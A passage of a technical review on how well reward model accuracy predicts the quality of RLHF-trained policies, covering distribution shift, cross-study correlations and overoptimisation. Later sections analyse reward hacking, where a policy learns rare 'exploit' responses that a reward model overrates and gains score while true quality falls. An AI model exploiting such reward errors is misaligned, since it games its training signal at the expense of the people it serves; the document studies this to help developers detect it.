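$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \max_{k>0} \left[ P\big(|\text{true score gap}| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,K}{k^2 \lambda} \right]$$

Here λ is connectivity and D is a constant. K grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with more training data. The first term is the share of test pairs with a clear difference in quality, and the second is a penalty for errors in the learned scores. Accuracy is therefore most likely to carry over when the test pairs differ clearly in quality and the training pairs cover the relevant differences.

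The limit describes the worst case. In simulations, low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts and responses, with new labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
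|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the lowest accuracy, as the theory predicts. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and gave no lower accuracy, and four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. The measure's main advantage is that a developer can calculate it without new labels, since it depends only on the text of the responses and on which ones raters compared, but it can't detect a change in the rule used to judge responses.

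### When the policy moves

Training a policy creates response shift even if the prompts and raters stay the same, because PPO moves the policy away from the responses that the reward model learned from. Ackermann and colleagues show that more data from the starting policy doesn't necessarily solve this. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for the starting policy's responses generally isn't the best fit for a later policy's. In their two-dimensional toy problem, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. Their language-model experiments measured win rates, not accuracy.

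A better policy can also make the test harder. The *Llama 2* helpfulness model was 80.7% accurate when annotators considered one response significantly better, 60.9% when it was slightly better, and 54.7% when the difference was negligible or unclear. If a policy improves until both of its responses are usually good, more pairs will be close, and overall accuracy will fall even if the reward model is no less accurate at each of these levels.

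Meta responded in 2023 by collecting new preferences on the latest version of the model before each round of tuning. Annotators supplied more than a million preferences in total, in weekly batches. *Llama 2* explains that accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the new responses, but it reports no measurement of the decline.

Meta has since published such a table for a different product, its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the models for these characters. Meta trained reward models on all the preference data available at each of four dates in 2024, then tested each model on every batch of data. The table covers pairs where annotators judged the final replies in existing conversations.

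| Latest training batch | September test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On each new batch, the existing reward model was 12 to 17 points less accurate than the one retrained with that batch. The retrained models did as well on later batches as on earlier ones, so the later batches were evidently not too hard to predict. When the annotators themselves chatted with the characters and judged each reply, the models scored 61% to 67% on their latest training batch but 50% to 55% on later batches.

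These drops may overstate the effect of the changing policy. The paper doesn't make clear whether Meta kept the test pairs in each batch out of training. If it didn't, or if pairs from the same conversation fell on both sides of the split, part of the gap is overfitting or leakage. The pattern of the drops gives some reason to suspect this. A policy that drifts steadily should cause larger drops over time, but the September model did about as badly in October as in December. Nie and colleagues attribute this to each batch capturing fairly distinct preferences.

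Meta reportedly kept its annotation guidelines largely consistent, which suggests that any real shift came from the prompts or responses. To separate their effects, a developer could have the old and new policies each respond to both old and new prompts, then ask the same raters to judge all four sets of pairs. A drop in accuracy on the new policy's responses to old prompts would then be due to the change in policy.

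Training on other models' responses can have a similar drawback. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares judges trained on responses from a Llama 3 model, Qwen3 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B, the policy they were meant to improve. Each judge improved on validation data from the same source as its training responses. But the judges trained on the Llama 3 and Qwen3 8B responses did not improve results on the final task, possibly because they failed to generalise to the policy's responses.

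A reward model can stay accurate as the policy it trains changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracks a judging model used to train Qwen3 1.7B on questions with known answers. Across 25,600 of the policy's responses, the judging model distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.956. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so the policy had not learned to get rewards for wrong answers.

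This was a favourable case, because the run lasted only 100 steps and the standard of correctness never changed. It was also easy to check, because the researchers could compare every response with an answer key. For open-ended responses, raters must instead label new pairs from the current policy. At 60% accuracy, 200 independent pairs give a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to reveal a drop as large as those at Meta.

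## Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy mainly because they expect it to predict how good the resulting policy will be. Five studies have checked this by comparing the accuracy of several reward models with the results they produced. Very inaccurate reward models gave bad results, and accuracy predicted best-of-n performance well. But among reasonably good reward models, higher accuracy often didn't improve results when the optimiser was PPO. Most of the studies measured accuracy on benchmarks, so they give only indirect evidence about how well accuracy on a random split predicts results.

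### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-n is the easiest case for a reward model because the policy never changes, so the reward model only has to pick out a good response from those the policy already generates.

Malik and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 113 reward models and their benchmark RewardBench 2. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

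The team built most of the wrong responses to be unambiguously wrong. For factuality, they asked language models to insert subtle errors into some responses, and kept only cases where two judging models agreed on which responses were accurate. For instruction following, they added a constraint to each prompt, such as avoiding the letter u, and used a program to check whether responses met it. They verified every mathematics and safety example by hand. In a domain called focus, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

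The sixth domain, ties, contains questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well here if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Held-out accuracy usually doesn't measure this ability because developers drop tied pairs.

To measure results, the team had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model with 8 billion parameters, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests. These covered mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, chat and instruction following. Each reward model then picked its favourite of the 16. The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and average results on the seven tests was 0.87. (A Pearson correlation is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.)

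Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. When they tried stronger ones, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice between them revealed little. Accuracy will probably predict less for a developer whose policy already gets most answers right, although that developer also has less to lose from a poor choice.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weaker but still clear relationship. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model and the same public preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward, which stood in for people's true preferences, and tested the other nine against it.

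Accuracy in this experiment is how often a reward model agreed with the gold one about pairs of responses from the original RewardBench. The outcome is the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised with the reward model being tested, and π* is the policy optimised with the gold reward. If π₀ averages 2.0 and π* averages 3.0, a policy that averages 2.7 has achieved 0.7 of the possible gain.

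For best-of-n with 1,280 responses per prompt, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75. Spearman's measure compares rankings, so it ignores the size of the gaps between models. Wen and colleagues also report a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result in about 83% of pairs.

### Training with PPO

PPO is a harder test because the reward model has to score responses that the starting policy would rarely have written. When Wen and colleagues switched from best-of-n to PPO, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61. With PPO, the more accurate of two reward models trained the better policy about 73% of the time.

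They also measured how well a developer would do by choosing the most accurate reward model. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for the best of the nine policies, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The most accurate reward model averaged 0.52, about what it would get if it always trained the second-best policy. A reward model chosen at random would average 0.31.

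These PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In a follow-up, a moderate penalty raised the Spearman correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40. With the same reward models and no penalty, the correlation was 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in the follow-up, so it can apparently change by more than 0.1 between sets of runs.

Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and measured each policy's average score across nine public tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

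| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

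Accuracy is useful for identifying very weak reward models. Of the models deliberately weakened by training on flipped preferences, the worst lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and the next worst left it almost unchanged at 54.2. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, so a developer can rule out such models before starting a PPO run.

Above a benchmark score of about 50, more accurate reward models no longer train better policies. The nine matched models' scores on RewardBench 2 span almost 19 points, but their policies' scores are within 1.2 points of one another. The lowest-scoring reward model in this group trained a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring one trained a policy that scored 59.8. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues (2024) had also found that reward models with different accuracies gave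 similar results with PPO.

The mismatched models did worse in PPO than their accuracy would suggest. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained model with Tulu 3 8B SFT but was trained differently afterward. These three had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and gave the best results in best-of-16, but in PPO the most accurate of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The gap remained when the team weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

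The other two mismatched models started from the right language model, but their training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. The policies trained with them scored one to four points below those trained with the matched models. Five mismatched models are too few to measure either effect precisely. Still, Malik and colleagues sensibly recommend applying a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own policy model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

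We can use their published scores to compare the two optimisers. If we leave out the three deliberately weak models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results is 0.65 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO, with the same 14 reward models and the same starting policy. The PPO correlation is negative because the mismatched models happened to have high scores, not because accuracy does harm. Among the nine matched models, the correlation with PPO results is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small group.

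*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies trained with moderately accurate reward models outperformed those trained with highly accurate ones. The reward models were trained to score the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers in QA-FEEDBACK, a question-answering dataset. They were based on Longformer, an older language model designed for long documents.

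This result goes further than the plateau on RewardBench 2 because it implies that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. One possible reason is that training also depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. But the result comes from one dataset and one family of small reward models, and the matched models on RewardBench 2 show no comparable decline. It suggests that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best choice, but it is weaker evidence that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

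### When people judge the policies

The experiments so far measured results with a gold reward model or automatic tests. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead asked people which policies they preferred. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different popular, high-scoring reward model from the RewardBench leaderboard.

The training used DPO. The starting policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred response, and one from a randomly chosen position in the ranking became the rejected response. The team then entered the nine policies anonymously on Chatbot Arena. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified Llama models.

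To measure accuracy, Frick and colleagues used 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 other language models. They built a second test from five public benchmarks with checkable answers. In this test, the reward model had to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one from the same language model. The two tests form a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of its policy |
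|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |

The starting policy had an Arena score of 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no detectable improvement, although all nine had done well on RewardBench. The best policy scored only 44 points above the worst, which on the usual Arena scale means users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time.

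Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes best predicted these scores, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. The overall accuracies in the table give a slightly lower correlation of 0.71, and accuracy on correctness gives 0.60.

Without the two Athene models, which rank first and second on both measures, the correlation between accuracy on human votes and Arena score drops from 0.71 to 0.28. OffsetBias trained the fourth-best policy despite having the second-lowest accuracy. Its accuracy was slightly below the 59.8% of a simple baseline that favours longer responses, so a few points of accuracy on human votes can reflect little more than a preference for length.

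Accuracy predicted the trained policies' Arena scores much better than some alternatives did. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models in the test data, then compared its ranking with the one based on human votes. How closely the two rankings matched had almost no correlation with the policies' Arena scores. Skywork's Gemma model matched the human ranking better than any of the other eight reward models (Spearman correlation 0.95) but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. Its errors mostly cancelled out over hundreds of comparisons between language models, but DPO learns from individual pairs.

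*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the same work by Frick, Li and colleagues, suggests that accuracy may be suitable for choosing a reward model for training, and rank correlation for choosing a judge to compare models.

A reward model's weakest area may matter more than its average. The team measured accuracy separately on six categories of prompts, including hard, easy, coding and mathematics. Accuracy correlated most strongly with Arena scores, at 0.80, when they used each reward model's accuracy in one of its weaker categories instead of a typical one. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training. This is plausible, but they tried many ways of combining the categories on only nine reward models, so the small improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 could easily be chance.

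RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The two Skywork models both scored above 92 on RewardBench, among the best results at the time, but the policies trained with them were no better than the starting policy.

### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of reward models in each study. A wide range makes a correlation look stronger, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Let r be the correlation in a varied group of reward models, and let u be the standard deviation of accuracy in a narrower group divided by that in the varied one. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation in the narrower group is

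$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With r = 0.87 and a quarter of the original spread, the correlation falls to 0.40.

The best-of-16 results from Malik and colleagues fit this formula well. Across all 17 reward models used in the PPO experiment, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.91 with best-of-16 results. Removing the three deliberately weak models cuts the spread of scores to 36% of the original. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.63, and the actual correlation is 0.65.

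The nine reward models that Frick and colleagues selected were all near the top of RewardBench, so the benchmark's negative correlation is weak evidence about whether it can distinguish good reward models from terrible ones. The correlation does show that RewardBench was a poor guide to choosing among the leading models, which is the choice developers were most likely to use it for.

A narrow range can't explain why the correlations for the 14 stronger reward models on RewardBench 2 had opposite signs for best-of-16 and PPO, because the range was identical for both. Apart from any effect of the slightly different sets of tests, the difference must come from the optimiser. Frick and colleagues used DPO in a way that is closer to best-of-n than to PPO in one respect, since the reward models only had to score responses from the starting policy. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require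 different properties in a reward model.

Accuracy on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations does seem less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues also tested their 17 reward models on those votes. Among the 14 stronger models, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results is −0.29, which could easily be chance in a group this size. The original RewardBench has a correlation of −0.81, again because the mismatched models scored highly.

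It also matters whether the accuracy test and the outcome measure use the same criteria. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the gold reward model supplied both the test labels and the final scores. Frick and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes for both. RewardBench 2 tests for correct answers, and so do most of the public tests used to measure its best-of-16 results. RewardBench, with its mix of safety, reasoning and deliberately tricky chat examples, has less in common with Chatbot Arena votes. A developer who wants a policy that people prefer therefore has reason to distrust a high score on a benchmark built around correct answers. The same applies to a developer who wants correct answers and relies on a benchmark built around human preferences.

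### How much can a few reward models show?

Training a policy for each reward model takes a lot of compute, so most of these correlations come from small samples. For a correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The 12,190 votes make each policy's Arena score fairly precise, but there are still only nine policies. For best-of-16 on RewardBench 2, the interval is about 0.82 to 0.91 if we treat the 113 reward models as independent. Many of them were variants trained by the same team, so the true uncertainty is larger.

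*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a more extreme example. It uses 2,830 preference pairs to test whether reward models can identify what a particular user wants. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met the user's personal criteria and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated both highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although the preferred responses scored somewhat higher. On the personal criteria, the preferred responses averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

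The team then used existing reward models to steer Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small policy, and had a larger language model judge its responses against the users' criteria. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policy's judged performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

The correlations that Ma and colleagues report don't support their claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. All their Spearman correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six reward models. If there were six, a random ranking would reach a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The confidence intervals they report for each policy's score cover uncertainty about that score, but not the uncertainty that comes from having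 so few reward models.

The comparison with the earlier benchmarks also favors the new one, because the policies answered the new benchmark's questions and the judge used the same criteria that had determined its preferred responses. A fairer comparison would use questions from none of the three benchmarks.

### Making accuracy more predictive

Wen and colleagues varied the test pairs while keeping the reward models and policies fixed, which shows more directly what makes an accuracy figure useful. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results better when both were measured on the same kind of prompt. For results on mathematics prompts, the Spearman correlation was 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts.

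This pattern did not hold with PPO. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with results in mathematics, and accuracy on safety prompts best predicted results in four of the five categories. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's behaviour on others. If so, a developer using PPO can't rely on accuracy in each category to predict where the policy will improve.

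The team also had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts. For PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results kept falling as that share rose, even when the new wording kept the original meaning. Rewording had less effect for best-of-n.

Drawing the test responses from the policy itself, instead of using RewardBench's original responses from many models, lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n but raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses had a clearer effect. The most informative pairs contained a middling and a poor response for best-of-n, and a very good and a middling response for PPO. The PPO result makes sense because PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, so the reward model increasingly has to rank good responses against each other. A held-out set with many easy pairs could miss errors that matter late in training.

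Testing reward models on the ten pairs from five responses per prompt, instead of on one pair, raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best ranking measure tried reached 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.69 for PPO. For comparison, the correlation for single pairs varied by about 0.04 from one random draw of test responses to another.

Part of the gain comes from having more data, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets with equal numbers of responses. Adding responses to each prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then simulated noisy raters and held the number of comparisons constant. The extra responses still helped for best-of-n, though the benefit of each additional response fell quickly, but they made little difference for PPO. A developer with a fixed labelling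 budget therefore has no strong reason to switch to five responses per prompt if the reward model is meant for PPO.

### Random splits and benchmarks

None of the four studies that report correlations tested accuracy on a random split of the reward models' own training data. Wen and colleagues set aside 7,052 preference pairs for validation, but calculated their correlations on RewardBench pairs labelled by the gold reward model. Frick and colleagues used human choices, but from a separate collection of Chatbot Arena votes. Malik and colleagues constructed their right and wrong responses, as did Ma and colleagues. Chen and colleagues probably came closest to a random split, because they built their experiment around a single dataset.

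The type of label affects how much reward models' scores can differ. On RewardBench 2, where nearly every prompt has a clear right answer, the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment scored between 6 and 73. On the human votes, the nine models in the DPO experiment scored between 57% and 67%, partly because people disagree. Five of those nine scored within two points of another model whose policy was at least 20 Arena points better or worse. With 2,000 held-out pairs and an accuracy near 62%, the margin of error is about two points, so a typical test set couldn't reliably rank such models by accuracy or predict which would train the better policy.

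Comparing datasets is harder still, because each has its own held-out pairs. Even on shared test pairs, accuracy may only weakly predict policy quality. Wen and colleagues trained ten further reward models on increasing portions of their data, from one tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for these models than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suggest that the ten models were too similar in accuracy. A developer faces a similar situation when deciding whether a new batch of preference data has improved the reward model.

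A clean held-out test should still detect reward models as badly damaged as the ones trained on flipped labels. There is much weaker evidence that, of two working reward models, the one that scores a few points higher will train a better policy, especially with PPO.

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Measure of results | Labels used for accuracy | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
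| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different shares of flipped labels | Best-of-1,280 | Gold reward model | Gold reward model's choices on RewardBench pairs | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Gold reward model | As above | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 leading public models | DPO | Votes on Chatbot Arena | Earlier votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.77 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 public and newly trained models | Best-of-16 | Seven public tests | Constructed right and wrong responses | 0.87 (Pearson) |
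| Malik and colleagues | 17, including 3 deliberately weak | PPO | Nine public tests | As above | 0.72 for all 17, −0.72 without the weak ones (Pearson, calculated from published scores) |
| Chen and colleagues | Longformer models of varying accuracy | Reinforcement learning | Relevance, factuality and completeness | Apparently from QA-FEEDBACK | Moderate accuracy gave the best policies |
| Ma and colleagues | Existing models, apparently 6 | Best-of-16 | Judging model with users' criteria | Constructed to meet or avoid users' criteria | 0.26 (Spearman) |
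| Ma and colleagues | As above | PPO | As above | As above | 0.37 (Spearman) |

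## Why can equally accurate reward models give different results?

Accuracy doesn't measure how large a reward model's scoring errors are or which responses they affect, but both matter once a developer optimises a policy against those scores. Small errors spread evenly over all responses have a limited effect, but a few large ones can make best-of-n selection choose bad responses even at 99% accuracy. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy very slowly if its scores are too close together.

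### When errors are small and even

Wen and colleagues analyse the mildest case, in which the reward model's score r is the gold reward r* plus independent noise z, and both are normally distributed:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim N(0, \sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Picking a response with a high score then means picking partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. On average, a response with score r has a gold reward of

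$$E[r^* \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}\, r = \rho^2 r$$

where ρ is the correlation between score and gold reward. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, ρ² is one half, and only half of the apparent gain is real.

Accuracy depends on the same correlation. For two responses drawn at random, the gap in score and the gap in gold reward are also normal, with correlation ρ. By a standard formula, two such variables have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Setting this equal to the accuracy a and solving for ρ gives

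$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big), \qquad \rho^2 = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

Wen and colleagues left the accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but the two forms are equivalent.

| Accuracy | Gold gain as a share of the gain in score (ρ²) | Gold gain as a share of what selecting by gold reward would achieve (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
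| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

At 75% accuracy, best-of-n achieves 71% of the possible improvement, although the reward model's scores show twice the actual improvement. Both figures are the same for every n, and the gold reward never falls as n grows. If all reward models behaved this way, a developer could learn everything about how they rank responses from their accuracy.

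The formula requires accuracy measured on pairs from the policy itself, with labels that always match the gold reward, which human labels don't. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, as in the earlier example, a reward model that is truly 90% accurate scores only 70%. The formula would then give 35% as the real share of the gain instead of 90%.

Wen and colleagues compared this curve with their best-of-n experiments and found outliers. Some combinations of reward model and gold reward had similar accuracy but behaved very differently. The gold reward hardly fell as n grew when it came from the model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the reward models tested when it came from a model trained with 15% of labels flipped. Independent normal noise can't cause a fall, so some of the errors must have had a different form.

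### Rare but large errors

Suppose that 0.5% of a policy's responses are exploits, meaning bad responses that the reward model scores above all others. Suppose also that the reward model ranks the remaining responses perfectly. A random pair contains exactly one exploit with probability 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 1%. The reward model gets those pairs wrong and almost all others right, so its accuracy is about 99%.

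In best-of-n, a single exploit among the n responses is enough to win. The chance of this is

$$1 - 0.995^n$$

which is 72% for n = 256. To see the effect on quality, suppose that the gold reward of ordinary responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that every exploit is worth −3. The last column of the table is for a second reward model that is also 99% accurate, but whose errors come from small, normal noise.

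| n | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average gold reward with exploits | Average gold reward with small, even errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 27.4% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 72.3% | −1.4 | 2.8 |

At n = 4, the two reward models are almost equally useful. At n = 256, one selects excellent responses and the other selects responses much worse than those picked at random.

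Noisy labels would make the exploits very hard to notice. If a quarter of the labels were flipped, the exploits would lower measured accuracy from 75% to 74.5%, which is well within the margin of error for 2,000 pairs. If the test responses came from other models that never write such exploits, accuracy wouldn't fall at all.

### Overoptimisation curves

The rise and fall in the third column is overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a policy against each one.

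They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average of the log ratio in PPO's penalty:

$$\mathrm{KL} = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For best-of-n, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 for n = 256. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

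Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors overtake it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimiser. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the peak gold reward and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also held up to 60,000.

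They attribute β mostly to unusual responses that the reward model's training data doesn't cover. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, but that stops being true once answers are far longer than any in the data. β fell smoothly as the reward models grew.

Gao and colleagues report one result that favours held-out measures. They suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whatever combination of model size and data had produced that loss, and they found weak evidence for this with best-of-1,000 sampling. But their reward models shared an architecture, a data source and a gold reward, so the models probably made similar kinds of errors. They also matched the models on held-out loss rather than accuracy.

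A KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward PPO reached at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings. Their formula suggests that fresh data would help more. If a developer collects new preferences and retrains the reward model k times during training, the final gold reward rises by β d ln k, provided α and β stay the same each time. This is a reason to retrain on each new batch of preferences, as Meta does.

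### Do the curves hold up?

The general pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's judgements were used in place of the gold reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They wanted to know how the peak depends on M, the number of training comparisons. They prove that if gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

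$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further therefore stops helping once K reaches about ln(pM), unless the developer collects more data.

In the experiment, the peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M) as the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000. By that formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak only about 80% as much as going from 600 to 6,000. For the smallest reward models, ln M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting finished responses, without training a policy.

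*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against relying on accuracy. The study trained judging models to choose the better of two stories, using a larger judge's labels as the gold standard. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

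The team then used the judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs of responses for the judge to compare. The less accurate verdict-only judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge's policy peaked at an Elo rating of 803 from the gold judge, then fell to 501, while the verdict-only judge's policy peaked at 961. Training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but the policy trained with the untrained version of that judge ended with a higher rating, 542 compared with 501.

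The gold judge may have been biased towards policies trained with the verdict-only judges. It was also a verdict-only model trained by the same method, so those policies may have learned quirks that it shared. Raychev and colleagues tried a different judge in a limited follow-up, but the results were inconclusive overall. The fall from 803 to 501 is harder to explain by such a bias, because the same gold judge rated the same policy both times.

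### Can a KL penalty contain the damage?

A penalty on KL divergence discourages moving far from the starting policy, but exploits may not be far away. In the example above, a policy that writes only exploits has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.005), or 5.3, about the same as best-of-540. PPO's objective is higher for this policy than for the starting policy whenever its average score is higher by more than 5.3β, where β is now the strength of the penalty.

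Extreme scores make the problem worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an error and study how often very large errors occur. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the scores of the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero.

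To build such a policy, take responses that score above some large t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. The cost in KL divergence is about

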